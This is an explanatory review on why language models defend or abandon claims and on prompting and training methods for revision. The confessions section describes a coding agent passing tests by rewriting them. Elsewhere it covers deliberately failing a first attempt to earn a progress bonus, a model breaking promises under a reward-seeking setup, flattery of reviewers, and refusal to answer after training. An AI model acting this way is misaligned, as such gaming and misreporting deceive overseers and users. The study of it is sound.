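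These differences are evidence against the simplest form of inheritance, in which models copy how people behave. Human text could still be the source, because models learn from what people write, which doesn't always match how they behave. For example, people who write about sunk costs mostly advise readers to ignore them. A model that had learned this advice would abandon failing projects more readily than the managers in the case studies.

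Knowledge of psychology could explain almost any result if it made GPT-4o act out the textbook account of dissonance but made o4-mini avoid the textbook mistake about investments. The explanation needs a rule for when models act out a known bias and when they avoid it. One possible rule is that models avoid what textbooks present as mistakes and act out what textbooks present as normal behaviour, but no experiment has tested this.

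### Corrections that rarely appear in writing

Human text may also be a poor sample of how people handle their errors. People often change their minds without saying so in print, and writers usually correct their mistakes before anyone else reads them. A model trained on finished documents would then learn from many claims but few examples of people withdrawing them.

Scientific papers are the best-documented example. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that invited psychologists to write about a published finding of their own that they no longer trusted because of errors they had made. The project's website received about 4,700 page views, but the first call, which ran from December 2017 to July 2018, produced statements about only six studies. A later call produced seven more. One contributor, Christopher Chabris, had reported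 in 1992 that chess masters recognise positions better with the right half of the brain. In his statement, he explained that the researchers had tried several rules for discarding unusual data and picked an uncommon one that supported their hypothesis. By 2019 other publications had cited the 1992 paper 28 times.

Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed researchers in several fields and found that losing confidence in one's own results was surprisingly common but rarely became public. They recruited partly through research methods groups, whose members may be unusually alert to errors in their own work. Even so, the survey suggests that researchers change their minds far more often than the scientific literature shows.

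Mathematical writing seems to have a similar gap. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used a model to examine 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical pretraining text. They found few examples of writers checking a result or abandoning a failing approach. Tsui found a similar shortage of correction words in standard post-training data.

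Gandhi and colleagues also showed that the shortage can matter. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, by rewarding correct solutions to a number puzzle, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen checked its work and changed approach much more often than Llama did. After extra pretraining on mathematical text selected for these behaviours, Llama improved as much as Qwen with the same rewards.

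Their explanation is that rewards can strengthen only what a model already does in some of its successful attempts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites further evidence from Yue and colleagues, who found that this kind of training rarely enables a model to solve problems that its pretrained version couldn't solve even in many attempts. If so, a model that almost never withdraws claims after pretraining is unlikely to learn to do so from rewards unless developers supply examples of withdrawal.

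Abandoning a failed calculation is different from conceding a point to someone who objects, so extra pretraining on puzzles or mathematics can't show where a habit of arguing comes from. A direct test would give two copies of a model extra pretraining on the same disputes, edited so that people shown to be wrong concede in one copy's data and hold out in the other's. Both copies would then receive identical post-training. If the copy trained on concessions gave up its wrong answers more readily but kept its correct ones just as often, that would be good evidence that models learn to defend their mistakes from the way people argue.

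## Human debiasing methods used as prompts

Psychologists have devised methods for getting people to reconsider, known as debiasing methods. Most consist of verbal instructions, so people who use a model can put them in a prompt even though they can't change its training.

Some of these methods are more likely than others to work on language models. Telling managers that nobody will blame them for a failed project eases a worry, and telling them that colleagues will judge their decision appeals to their concern for their reputation. Nobody has shown that models have such worries, so there is no reason to expect these methods to work on models as they do on people. Asking managers to list the signs that a competitor will win changes the information they consider, and a prompt can do the same for a model.

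### Corrected answers and spoiled answers

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. When its user asks it to think again about each one, it corrects 15 of its 30 wrong answers but abandons 14 of its 70 right ones, so it ends with 71 right. A researcher who tried the prompt only on the wrong answers would find that it corrects half of them, and one who tried it only on the right answers would find that it spoils a fifth, but neither would see that it raises overall accuracy by only one point.

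If a is the share of answers that are right at first, f is the share of wrong answers that the prompt fixes and s is the share of right answers that it spoils, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s

In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.01. The table shows what the same prompt would do if the model had started with more or fewer right answers.

| Right at first (of 100) | Fixed | Spoiled | Right afterwards |
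|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | 6 | 59 |
| 50 | 25 | 10 | 65 |
| 70 | 15 | 14 | 71 |
| 90 | 5 | 18 | 77 |

A researcher who tested this prompt on hard questions would recommend it, but it would lower accuracy by 13 points on questions that the model mostly gets right. At 90% accuracy, a prompt that fixes half of the errors raises accuracy only if it spoils fewer than one in 18 right answers. The table may overstate the harm on easy questions, because it uses the same rate of abandoned right answers for all questions. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that models abandoned right answers far less often in elementary mathematics than in moral disputes.

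Asking again can be useful even when accuracy barely changes, because it helps to separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones. In the example, the model keeps 71 answers, of which 56 (79%) are right. It changes 29, and only 15 of the new answers (52%) are right. A user could accept the unchanged answers and check the others elsewhere.

A fair test also needs a control in which the user just repeats the question, since some answers will change by chance. Only changes beyond those in the control can be attributed to the prompt's wording.

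In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find problems with their answers and improve them. Without outside feedback, accuracy usually fell. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which kept it from changing right answers to wrong ones. The models Huang's team tested did not reason at length before answering, as many do now, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Any test that counts corrections but not newly introduced errors can still have the same flaw as the earlier studies.

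### Asking for fairness

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared asking people to be fair with asking them to consider the opposite, which means asking themselves whether they would judge the evidence the same way if it had pointed the other way. They ran two experiments with 150 participants, one on biased assimilation of new evidence about social issues and the other on biased ways of testing an impression of someone's personality.

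In both experiments, asking people to consider the opposite reduced the bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The researchers call the fairness request more "demand-laden", meaning that it hints more strongly at what the experimenter wants, so a wish to please the experimenter can't easily explain the result. A more likely reason is that people who already think they are fair see nothing to change when asked to be fair, whereas considering the opposite gives them a specific task.

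*CogBias* tried requests for fairness on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The table shows the average change in their scores.

| Type of question | Gist of the added instruction | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements and decisions | Use only the objective facts and evaluate all options fairly | −4.4 |
| Which of two answers is better | Ignore the order, which is random | −1.1 |
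| People from different social groups | Avoid stereotypes and say "Unknown" if unsure | +5.9 |
| Opinion surveys | The options are in random order | +40.5 |

The two improvements are less impressive than they look. For the survey questions, the researchers both added the note and shuffled the options, then measured how often the models picked the first one. If the original surveys tended to list a popular answer first, shuffling alone would reduce that number. For the questions about social groups, the score covers only cases in which the text doesn't give enough information to answer, so a model that always answered "Unknown" would get full marks. The dataset also contains versions in which the text does give the answer, and testing on these could show how often the instruction turns a right answer into a wrong one.

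The fall in scores on judgement questions is also hard to interpret. The score is the share of cases in which the model gave the same answer to a scenario with and without a biasing detail, such as news of a competitor's failure. An instruction to think carefully might make a model's estimates more cautious in general, which would lower this score even if the biasing detail had no more influence than before.

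The average also hides large differences between biases. The instruction raised the models' scores on the framing effect from 17.7% to 24.3%. On the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell winning investments and keep losing ones, it lowered them from 82.4% to 62.8%. The disposition effect is the closest of the reported biases to escalation of commitment, and the instruction seems to have done harm there.

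A request to be rational did slightly better. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 16 questions from psychology experiments to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. One pair of questions works like this:

- You receive $1,000. You can then take another $500 for certain, or a 50% chance of another $1,000.
- You receive $2,000. You must then give up $500 for certain, or accept a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

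Both questions offer a choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first question and the gamble in the second. Someone who cares only about the final amounts, as the standard economic theory of rational choice assumes, would make the same choice both times.

The researchers added a sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses that theory. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences, such as the pair above, and by 3.3 points on questions about beliefs, which included tests of confirmation bias. The second increase was less certain statistically. Both figures are net changes that already account for the spoiled answers, but they are small given that the models often gave the typical human answer to preference questions more than half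 the time.

### Considering the opposite

Other studies also find that considering the opposite helps people, though the effects vary in size. In a puzzle by Peter Wason, people must discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other sets of three and being told whether they fit. Most suspect something like "even numbers that go up by two" and test only sets that match, such as 8, 10, 12, so they don't learn that the rule is "increasing numbers". Trying 1, 2, 3 would show them that their rule is too narrow, and trying 6, 4, 2 would show that descending numbers don't fit. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* reports that people trained to use opposites solved the puzzle significantly more often.

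The benefit was smaller in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, where a high initial score tended to raise people's ratings of a supplier. Considering the opposite lowered some of these ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on others. The reductions were only just significant, and only on a one-tailed test.

According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024), the method may work by making people less certain and less reliant on whichever scenario comes to mind most easily. This mechanism wouldn't require a person to care about being wrong, so it could apply to a model. But it would also make people less sure of well-founded views.

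Herzog and Hertwig used the method without discarding the original answer. They asked people to estimate facts, consider why they might be wrong, and estimate again, then averaged the two estimates. Averaging improved accuracy about ten times as much as it did when people simply guessed twice. It helps most when the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the first guess is 50 too high and the second is 20 too low, the average is only 15 too high. If the person repeats the same reasoning and the second guess is 60 too high, the average is 55 too high. Thinking of reasons for being wrong makes it more likely that the second guess will miss in a different direction.

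The same procedure would suit a model's percentages. A user could ask for a probability, ask why it might be wrong, ask for a new probability, and average the two. If the model gave a right answer at 90% and then lowered its estimate to 40%, the average would be 65%, so the answer would still be rated more likely right than wrong.

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, describes Herzog and Hertwig's experiment and turns the method into a prompt of four words. He asked GPT-4o a question and followed its answer with "Could you be wrong?" He gives three main examples:

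- GPT-4o had to assign words to Sara or John. It gave "home" and "children" to Sara and "salary" and "office" to John. After the prompt, it said that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes.
- It answered a multiple-choice question about a disease of the Glianorex, an organ that researchers had invented, although "I don't know" was an option. After the prompt, it said that the disease appeared to be fictional.
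- It explained the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people are less satisfied when they have more options, without mentioning any doubt. After the prompt, it brought up the controversy over the effect, which a pooled analysis of 50 experiments had found to be "virtually zero" on average.

Hills ran each example more than ten times with similar results, and found comparable behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The examples show that a model can have relevant knowledge that its first answer leaves out. They don't show whether the prompt improves accuracy, because all the first answers were faulty or incomplete. "Yes, I could be wrong" is true of almost any answer, so a model could give a fluent list of reasons for doubting a correct answer.

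The prompt invites doubt, but it also lets the model write a longer reply. The Sara and John request told GPT-4o not to include any additional text, so it could not explain its first answer. A follow-up such as "Tell me more about your answer" would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra length alone.

Hills suggests asking the question repeatedly to draw out more criticisms. In a test on a moral dilemma, this eventually led the model to mention omission bias, a preference for harmful inaction over harmful action that researchers had found in answers to such dilemmas. But the model also listed many other biases, and a user who didn't already know the right one could not have picked it out.

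Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) provide more controlled evidence in *Debias It Yourself*. They adapted five methods that reduce stereotyping in people and delivered them to three models as examples in the prompt, as extra training, or as guidance for revising an answer. Guided revision, alone or combined with the training, had the best average ranks in a comparison that included 11 other debiasing methods. The best results combined an average bias of 2% with 90% accuracy on reasoning tests. Reporting both figures helps reveal whether a method reduces bias by making the model worse at everything. But the figures don't show how many answers revision corrected and how many it spoiled, and stereotyping differs from defending an earlier claim. Still, the result suggests that a model does better with specific guidance on how to revise than when simply asked to think again.

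### Explaining the other outcome

The firefighter students held on to a discredited belief more firmly after writing an explanation of it. Anderson, who led that study, later asked people to explain why the opposite might be true, a technique called counter-explanation. Several experiments found that counter-explanation reduces belief perseverance, according to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023). Anderson also found that it helped to have people explain every possible outcome before they read any evidence, perhaps because they saw how easily they could explain any result.

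Siebert and Siebert compared counter-explanation with two other techniques in an experiment with 251 people. Participants gave their opinion on a topic, read misinformation about it, and then learned that it was false. The researchers measured each technique's effect by comparing people's final opinions with their initial ones. Writing a counter-explanation had a medium-sized effect. Teaching people about belief perseverance, much like the "process" debriefing in the suicide-note experiments, worked about as well and took them less effort. Giving people ready-made counter-arguments had a very large effect.

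Of the three methods, ready-made counter-arguments are the least useful to someone who doesn't know the truth, because whoever writes them must know which claim is false. Counter-explanation doesn't require this, so it's easier to turn into a general prompt, such as "Write the strongest case for the other answer, then decide."

Nikeghbal and colleagues' results suggest that this prompt could be harmful, because models abandoned 55.7% of their correct answers on average when they knew that the opposing argument was their own. At that rate, a model with 70 right answers out of 100 would lose 39 of them and end with 61 right even if its counter-arguments led it to correct all 30 wrong answers. A prompt that asked for the case on both sides might do less damage, since these models had argued for only one side.

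The human experiments don't reveal this danger because they start with a belief that has lost its support. The firefighter students had no good reason for their new opinion, so anything that moved them back towards their old one counted as an improvement. Someone who applies counter-explanation to every belief will apply it to well-founded ones too, as will a user who adds the prompt to every conversation.

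Besides the one-line request, Bini and colleagues tried two longer prompts on three of their questions about money and risk. The first told the model to work out the rational choice in four steps, by listing the possible outcomes, assigning a value to each, weighting the values by their probabilities and adding them up. It didn't help. The second summarised Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on how people misjudge risks and told the model to avoid these mistakes. It reduced the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points and raised the share of typical human answers by about 20.

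Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information hinders the models. But the four-step procedure was also fairly detailed and had a smaller effect, so the content of the summary may matter more than its length. The summary described what people do when they face such choices, and the models then did the same. GPT-4o's opinion of Putin may have followed textbook accounts of dissonance in a similar way, though it would have learned these in training rather than from its prompt. If so, a warning such as "People tend to defend their earlier answers, so avoid this" could backfire, and describing the behaviour the user wants would be safer.

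### Answering to an audience

Making people accountable means telling them that they will have to justify their decisions to someone. Lerner (2003) describes conditions under which this reduces a bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. In an earlier review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) conclude that accountability is most likely to make people think self-critically if they learn of it before forming an opinion and don't know what their audience believes. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for justifications instead, and people who know what their audience wants to hear can say it.

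*Do the Right Thing* describes the problem of a known audience in a more realistic setting, a simulated meeting about an advertisement with staff from several advertising agencies. Being accountable sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

The benefits of accountability have not always replicated. According to an earlier report, holding people accountable makes them less prone to avoid losses irrationally. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) found no such effect in two experiments, whether people had to answer for how they made a decision or for its result.

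A prompt version of accountability would be something like "An expert whose views you don't know will review your reasoning." Researchers don't seem to have tested this on a model separately from other instructions. Accountability is supposed to work in people because they care how others will judge them. A model without that concern might still respond to the prompt by writing out its reasoning more fully, but a user can ask for that directly.

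Telling a model its audience's views could make matters worse, because models already tend to give in when someone objects. A useful test would give a model the same evidence under three prompts, in which the reviewer's opinion is unknown, agrees with the model's earlier answer or contradicts it. If the final answers followed the reviewer's opinion, the prompt would have produced flattery rather than careful thought.

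### Threats and minimum goals

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) is the best-known comparison of ways to reduce escalation of commitment. Simonson and Staw tested six techniques, which Pala, Vriens and Vennix describe in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*. The table shows how each technique affected people's investment after bad results, and whether there is reason to expect the same effect in a language model.

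| Technique | Effect on investment | Reason to carry over to a model |
|---|---|---|
| List the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No reduction | Acts on information, but there is no benefit to carry over |
| Set minimum results in advance, and change policy if they aren't met | Reduced | Yes, because it supplies a standard to compare the results with |
| Reduce people's concern about justifying themselves | Reduced | No, because it acts on a worry |
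| Tell people that their decisions reveal their ability | No reduction | No, because it acts on self-image |
| Judge people on how they decide | Reduced | Little, because it acts mainly on reputation |
| Judge people on how their first investment turns out | Increased | No, because it acts on reputation |

The two results on accountability are now doubtful. Researchers later followed the original procedure as closely as they could and found neither effect. A second attempt, with a stronger instruction and more participants, also found neither. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* suggests that such results may be mixed because judging people on how they decide leads them to look for information more evenly but takes time to affect their investments.

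We have no reason to expect self-affirmation to carry over to models either, because it also acts on self-image. A prompt about threats to self-image can still affect a model by leading it to imitate a kind of person. When Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors, the share of rational answers to preference questions fell by 3.9 points, presumably because the models had learned how such people tend to choose. A model told that mistakes are nothing to be ashamed of might likewise imitate someone relaxed about being wrong, who might give up right answers as readily as wrong ones.

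### Limits for agents

Minimum goals are easy to adapt for an agent. Before it starts, the user could ask it to write down which results would show that its plan has failed, and tell it to stop or start again if they occur. Axt and To describe a similar approach to hiring. In one experiment, choosing the criteria before seeing the candidates eliminated gender bias. Once someone has seen the evidence, they can choose a standard that their favourite option meets.

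Who sets the limit may also matter. Pala and colleagues describe experiments by Boulding and colleagues (1997) on failing new products. Better information did not reduce escalation, because managers distorted it to justify their commitment. The two most effective procedures made the decision depend less on the managers' own interpretation. One gave them a stopping rule fixed in advance, and the other separated the later decision from the original one.

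Pala and colleagues' own experiment suggests that information about what to check can still help. Business students supported a new strategy for a supermarket chain, wrote down why it was good, and then learned that it was performing badly. They could invest up to €1 million more in it. Students without any help invested an average of €624,000, compared with €489,000 for those given a list of important factors to monitor and €433,000 for those given a diagram of how such factors influence each other. The reduction was statistically significant for the diagram but only marginally so for the list. Both aids directed people to specific things to check, unlike Simonson and Staw's instruction to list advantages and disadvantages.

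An agent could apply a stopping rule badly even if it wrote the rule itself. In Sadhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini usually recognised that new evidence weakened its case but seldom changed its conclusion. If a computer can check the rule's condition, a program outside the agent can apply the rule more reliably. The reminders in Chen and colleagues' experiment worked partly this way.

Choosing the limit is a separate problem. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, a check at the first visible sign of trouble would typically have saved 11 steps but not rescued the run. Such a check would be worth making only if the agent could use those steps for a new attempt or hand over the task. A strict limit would also end some runs that were about to succeed, since most successful runs contained errors too. Researchers should count the successes a limit prevents as well as the steps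 it saves. Limits can also make people less alert to bad news, because a result close to the target may seem encouraging even when the project is failing.

When people have someone else make the later decision, they remove the person who has a mistake to justify. This is simple with a model, because a user can give the work to a fresh copy. The copy has no mistake to justify, but it also doesn't see the earlier conversation, so it may benefit from having different information. When Xiao and Yu told agents that a dead-end search was another assistant's work, the agents were no more likely to leave it. A copy that inherits the old notes will probably follow the same lead, so the user should pass on the error messages and test results but leave out the previous diagnosis.

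## Training models to revise their claims

A prompt affects a model only while it is in the context window, so a user has to add it to every conversation. Training can change how the model responds in every conversation without a prompt. It can also do more harm, because users can't remove a bad habit learned in training the way they can leave out a bad prompt.

### What one session did for people

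People can also learn to be less biased, at least on tests. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) gave people one training session, either a 30-minute video or a computer game that took about an hour. Both explained three biases and suggested remedies, such as considering alternative explanations. In one game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions prone to the biases. After each level, they learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on new problems.

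The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the tendency to think oneself less biased than others, and the tendency to explain behaviour by character instead of circumstances. The second covered three other biases, including anchoring. In all, 481 people completed the session and took a test before it and another straight after. Of these, 388 took a third test online 8 or 12 weeks later. The table shows how far their bias scores fell.

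| | Straight after | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

The game reduced confirmation bias by d = 1.09 immediately after the session and by d = 0.58 eight weeks later. Forms of the bias that the game had not covered also declined.

The study had no untrained group, so part of the fall may come from taking similar tests three times. Repeated testing can't explain why the game worked better than the video, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. Morewedge and colleagues credit the game's personal feedback and practice, but the game also lasted about twice as long as the video.

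The main doubt is whether such training helps outside the test. Morewedge and colleagues describe many earlier failures, such as weather forecasters who judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge. The best evidence that training can transfer comes from *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field*, in which 290 graduate students solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Their timetables determined whether they had the training before or after the case. Students trained before the case were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis, according to the abstract quoted in MindBlog's *Training to reduce cognitive biases* (2019).

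PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* notes that this is a single field experiment and takes the result as evidence that training doesn't make people overcorrect. But the hypothesis in this case led to the worse solution, so students who had learned to reject whatever they first believed would also have done well.

### Rewarding a better second attempt

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to teach Google's Gemini models to improve on their own first attempts. After each first attempt at a mathematics problem, right or wrong, the model was told that its solution might contain an error and that it should correct any error. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved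 52.6% of the problems at the first attempt and only 41.4% at the second.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate corrections. When the examples were its own successful corrections, it changed even more right answers to wrong ones, presumably because it had seen no examples of keeping a right answer. When the examples paired wrong answers with right ones and also included right answers left unchanged, it stopped changing its answers altogether. Rewarding correct answers had a similar result, because a model can earn the same reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it.

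Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the model in two stages. In the first, they rewarded its second attempts while keeping its first attempts close to those of the original model, so that it still had errors to practise on. In the second, they rewarded both attempts and added a bonus for progress:

bonus = α × (score of second attempt − score of first attempt)

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0, and α is 2. Two right answers earn 2 points, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3, and a right answer followed by a wrong one loses 1. A model would therefore earn the most by deliberately failing its first attempt and then correcting it. Gemini showed no sign of doing this, since its first attempts were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

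The table shows results on 500 test problems. "Fixed" and "spoiled" are shares of all the problems.

| Gemini 1.5 Flash | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Two-stage training with the bonus | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

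Before training, the model's second attempt scored 11.2 points lower than its first. After training, it scored 4.4 points higher. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. On mathematics, then, the model mainly learned not to give in when told without evidence that its answer might be wrong. On programming problems, another Gemini model improved more at fixing wrong answers. The share of problems it fixed rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the share it spoiled fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

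The method needs a reliable way to check every answer during training, and Kumar and colleagues tried only one round of revision. Successful corrections may also be too rare for rewards to strengthen. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that under standard reinforcement learning, models that also process images turned a wrong answer into a right one in at most 0.3% of samples, even when the researchers added words such as "Wait".

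Later methods therefore supply corrections or train the parts of self-correction separately. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes one that trains checking and correcting as distinct skills. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), researchers used solutions that contained a wrong step. They trained models to prefer flagging the error and then giving the right step over continuing from the mistake. The training used only 8,416 examples, but the seven models gained just one point or so on average on the two main mathematics tests. On one of these tests, Qwen3-8B gained 0.6 points, compared with 0.5 from training without any self-correction. The researchers suggest that newer models gain less because they already correct themselves more often.

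### Accepting good objections and resisting bad ones

Models can also be trained to respond to another model's arguments, rather than only to review their own work. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions for up to four turns and generated several alternative replies at each turn. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer in the turns that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies. This rewarded a model for keeping its answer when its opponent was wrong and changing it when its opponent was right.

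They compared three versions of the training: one with only examples of accepting a correction, one with only examples of resisting a false argument, and one with equal numbers of both. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B on new debates, half of which started from a right answer and half from a wrong one.

| Training | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
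| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist attempts to change its answers nearly destroyed its ability to accept corrections. It also didn't help the model keep right answers, apparently because in some training runs the model learned to refuse to answer at all. The same training helped the two smaller models keep right answers more often, but they too lost nearly all their ability to accept corrections.

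When the researchers replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?" to every answer, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. After resisting-only training, accuracy fell by just 0.4 points, but it was only 43.9% before the challenge. Measuring only the drop would have missed this loss of accuracy. After balanced training, the model's accuracy was 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it.

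The researchers examined a smaller version, Llama-3.1-8B, to find out what determined whether a trained model gave way. The probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to its opponent's predicted its decision about 96% of the time. How confident either side sounded made no reliable difference. Judging answers by their plausibility is better than yielding to a confident tone, but a model that finds a false answer very plausible will probably keep it. The debates covered only questions with short, checkable answers, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that the training could make models more "stubborn" and so harder to control.

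### Copying an ideal reasoner's guesses

Whether an answer is right or wrong is only a rough guide to how far a belief should change. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to copy a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. The model acted as a booking assistant for a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, it recommended one of three flights, and the traveller then revealed which one they preferred. The traveller's tastes in price, duration, stops and departure time were hidden and did not change. The program began by treating all 624 possible sets of tastes as equally likely. If the traveller chose a $750 nonstop flight over a $100 flight with two stops, the program ruled out every set in which only a low price mattered.

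Some models learned from this program's recommendations, and others from a teacher that always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. The table shows how often each recommended the right flight after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Copied the right choices | Copied the ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
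| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The ideal reasoner went from 58% to 81%, and people who played the assistant for some of the travellers went from 39% to 47%. The ideal reasoner's guesses, many of them wrong, taught the model better than the right answers did. Qiu and colleagues expected this because the guesses show a learner how to stay uncertain. A teacher that already knows the traveller's tastes is right in the first round for reasons the model cannot work out.

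The skill partly transferred to other tasks. Training only on flights raised Gemma's accuracy after five rounds from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on real products in a simulated web shop. When 500 people acted as the travellers, the trained models improved from round to round, but the untrained ones did well from the start because many people like cheap flights.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, investigated what the training had changed inside Gemma. They estimated the model's belief about the traveller from its internal activity, then used the ideal reasoner's formula to calculate recommendations from that belief. The model trained to copy the ideal reasoner matched the ideal recommendations 84% of the time, and the recommendations calculated from its beliefs matched them 86% of the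 time. For the model trained to copy the right choices, the figures were 69% and 78%, so it held information about the traveller that it wasn't using. GPT-5-mini had a similar gap between evidence and conclusion in Sadhu and colleagues' tests.

This method works only if somebody can compute the ideal answer for the training task. Qiu and colleagues tried it only on fairly small models that don't reason at length. Each round of the booking task has new flights, so the model has to learn from a wrong recommendation but never has to decide whether to defend or retract it.

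### A separate report that is rewarded for honesty

A model that won't revise its answer might still admit what is wrong with it. In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a method called confessions. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) describes a confession as a self-report that follows the main answer and earns a separate reward for honesty. Suppose a coding agent passes its tests by rewriting them. If one score covers everything, the agent could lose its reward by admitting this. With separate scores, it keeps whatever its answer earned and gains more by confessing. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the confessions rarely omitted misbehaviour.

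The method resembles an amnesty, in that people may admit mistakes more readily when admission isn't punished. Simonson and Staw's result on self-justification and Rohrer and colleagues' survey of researchers are consistent with this, but neither tests an amnesty directly.

Rewarding a model for honest reports differs from offering a person amnesty. An amnesty works on someone who knows about a mistake and fears the consequences of admitting it, and that person has to hear the promise and believe it. A reward in training makes honest reports more likely whether or not the model has any information about how it is scored, and nobody has shown that fear was what kept the model from reporting honestly.

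A confession also doesn't correct the main answer. The reward for that answer stays the same, so a model could learn to keep defending a false claim there while admitting in its confession that the claim is false. The admission would help only someone who reads the confession.

Finally, a model can confess only what it can detect. Misbehaviour such as rewriting a test shows up in the record of the agent's actions, but an honest mistake may not. In Tsui's tests, models recognised few of their own errors.

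Training may also teach a model to be honest only when it expects a grader to reward honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests for this by training a model on invented documents. In one version, the documents claim that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means while its leadership demands honesty, and in the other they claim the reverse. After the first version, a model at a late stage of reinforcement learning broke an explicit promise 87% of the time. That rate would show that the model's honesty depends on its view of the grader only if it differed after the second version, since a model might break its promises whatever it had read.

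*Split Personality Training* also points out that confession training could, in theory, make a model's ordinary work worse, because it adjusts the same network that does that work. The paper proposes instead training a small add-on to the network to report honestly, and keeping it switched off while the model writes its main answer. Asking for a report in the prompt may not be enough. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* examines a single scenario, in which a report that the model wrote alongside its answer mirrored the answer.

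### Training models to say what influenced an answer

A user who suggests an answer and hears it repeated can't tell whether the model would have given it anyway. In *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested whether models can report this. They gave a model a question along with information that pointed to some answer, such as a user's suggestion. If the model gave that answer, they removed the information and asked the question four more times. They counted the information as influential if the model repeated the answer at most once, and as not influential if it did so at least three times.

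Each reply had to end with a line naming what the answer relied on, or "none". Zhou and colleagues scored these lines by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential cases credited + share of non-influential cases not credited)

A model that always writes "none" scores 0.50, as does one that always credits the user. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had made a difference. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of those suggestions, but it also credited 65% of the ones that had made no difference.

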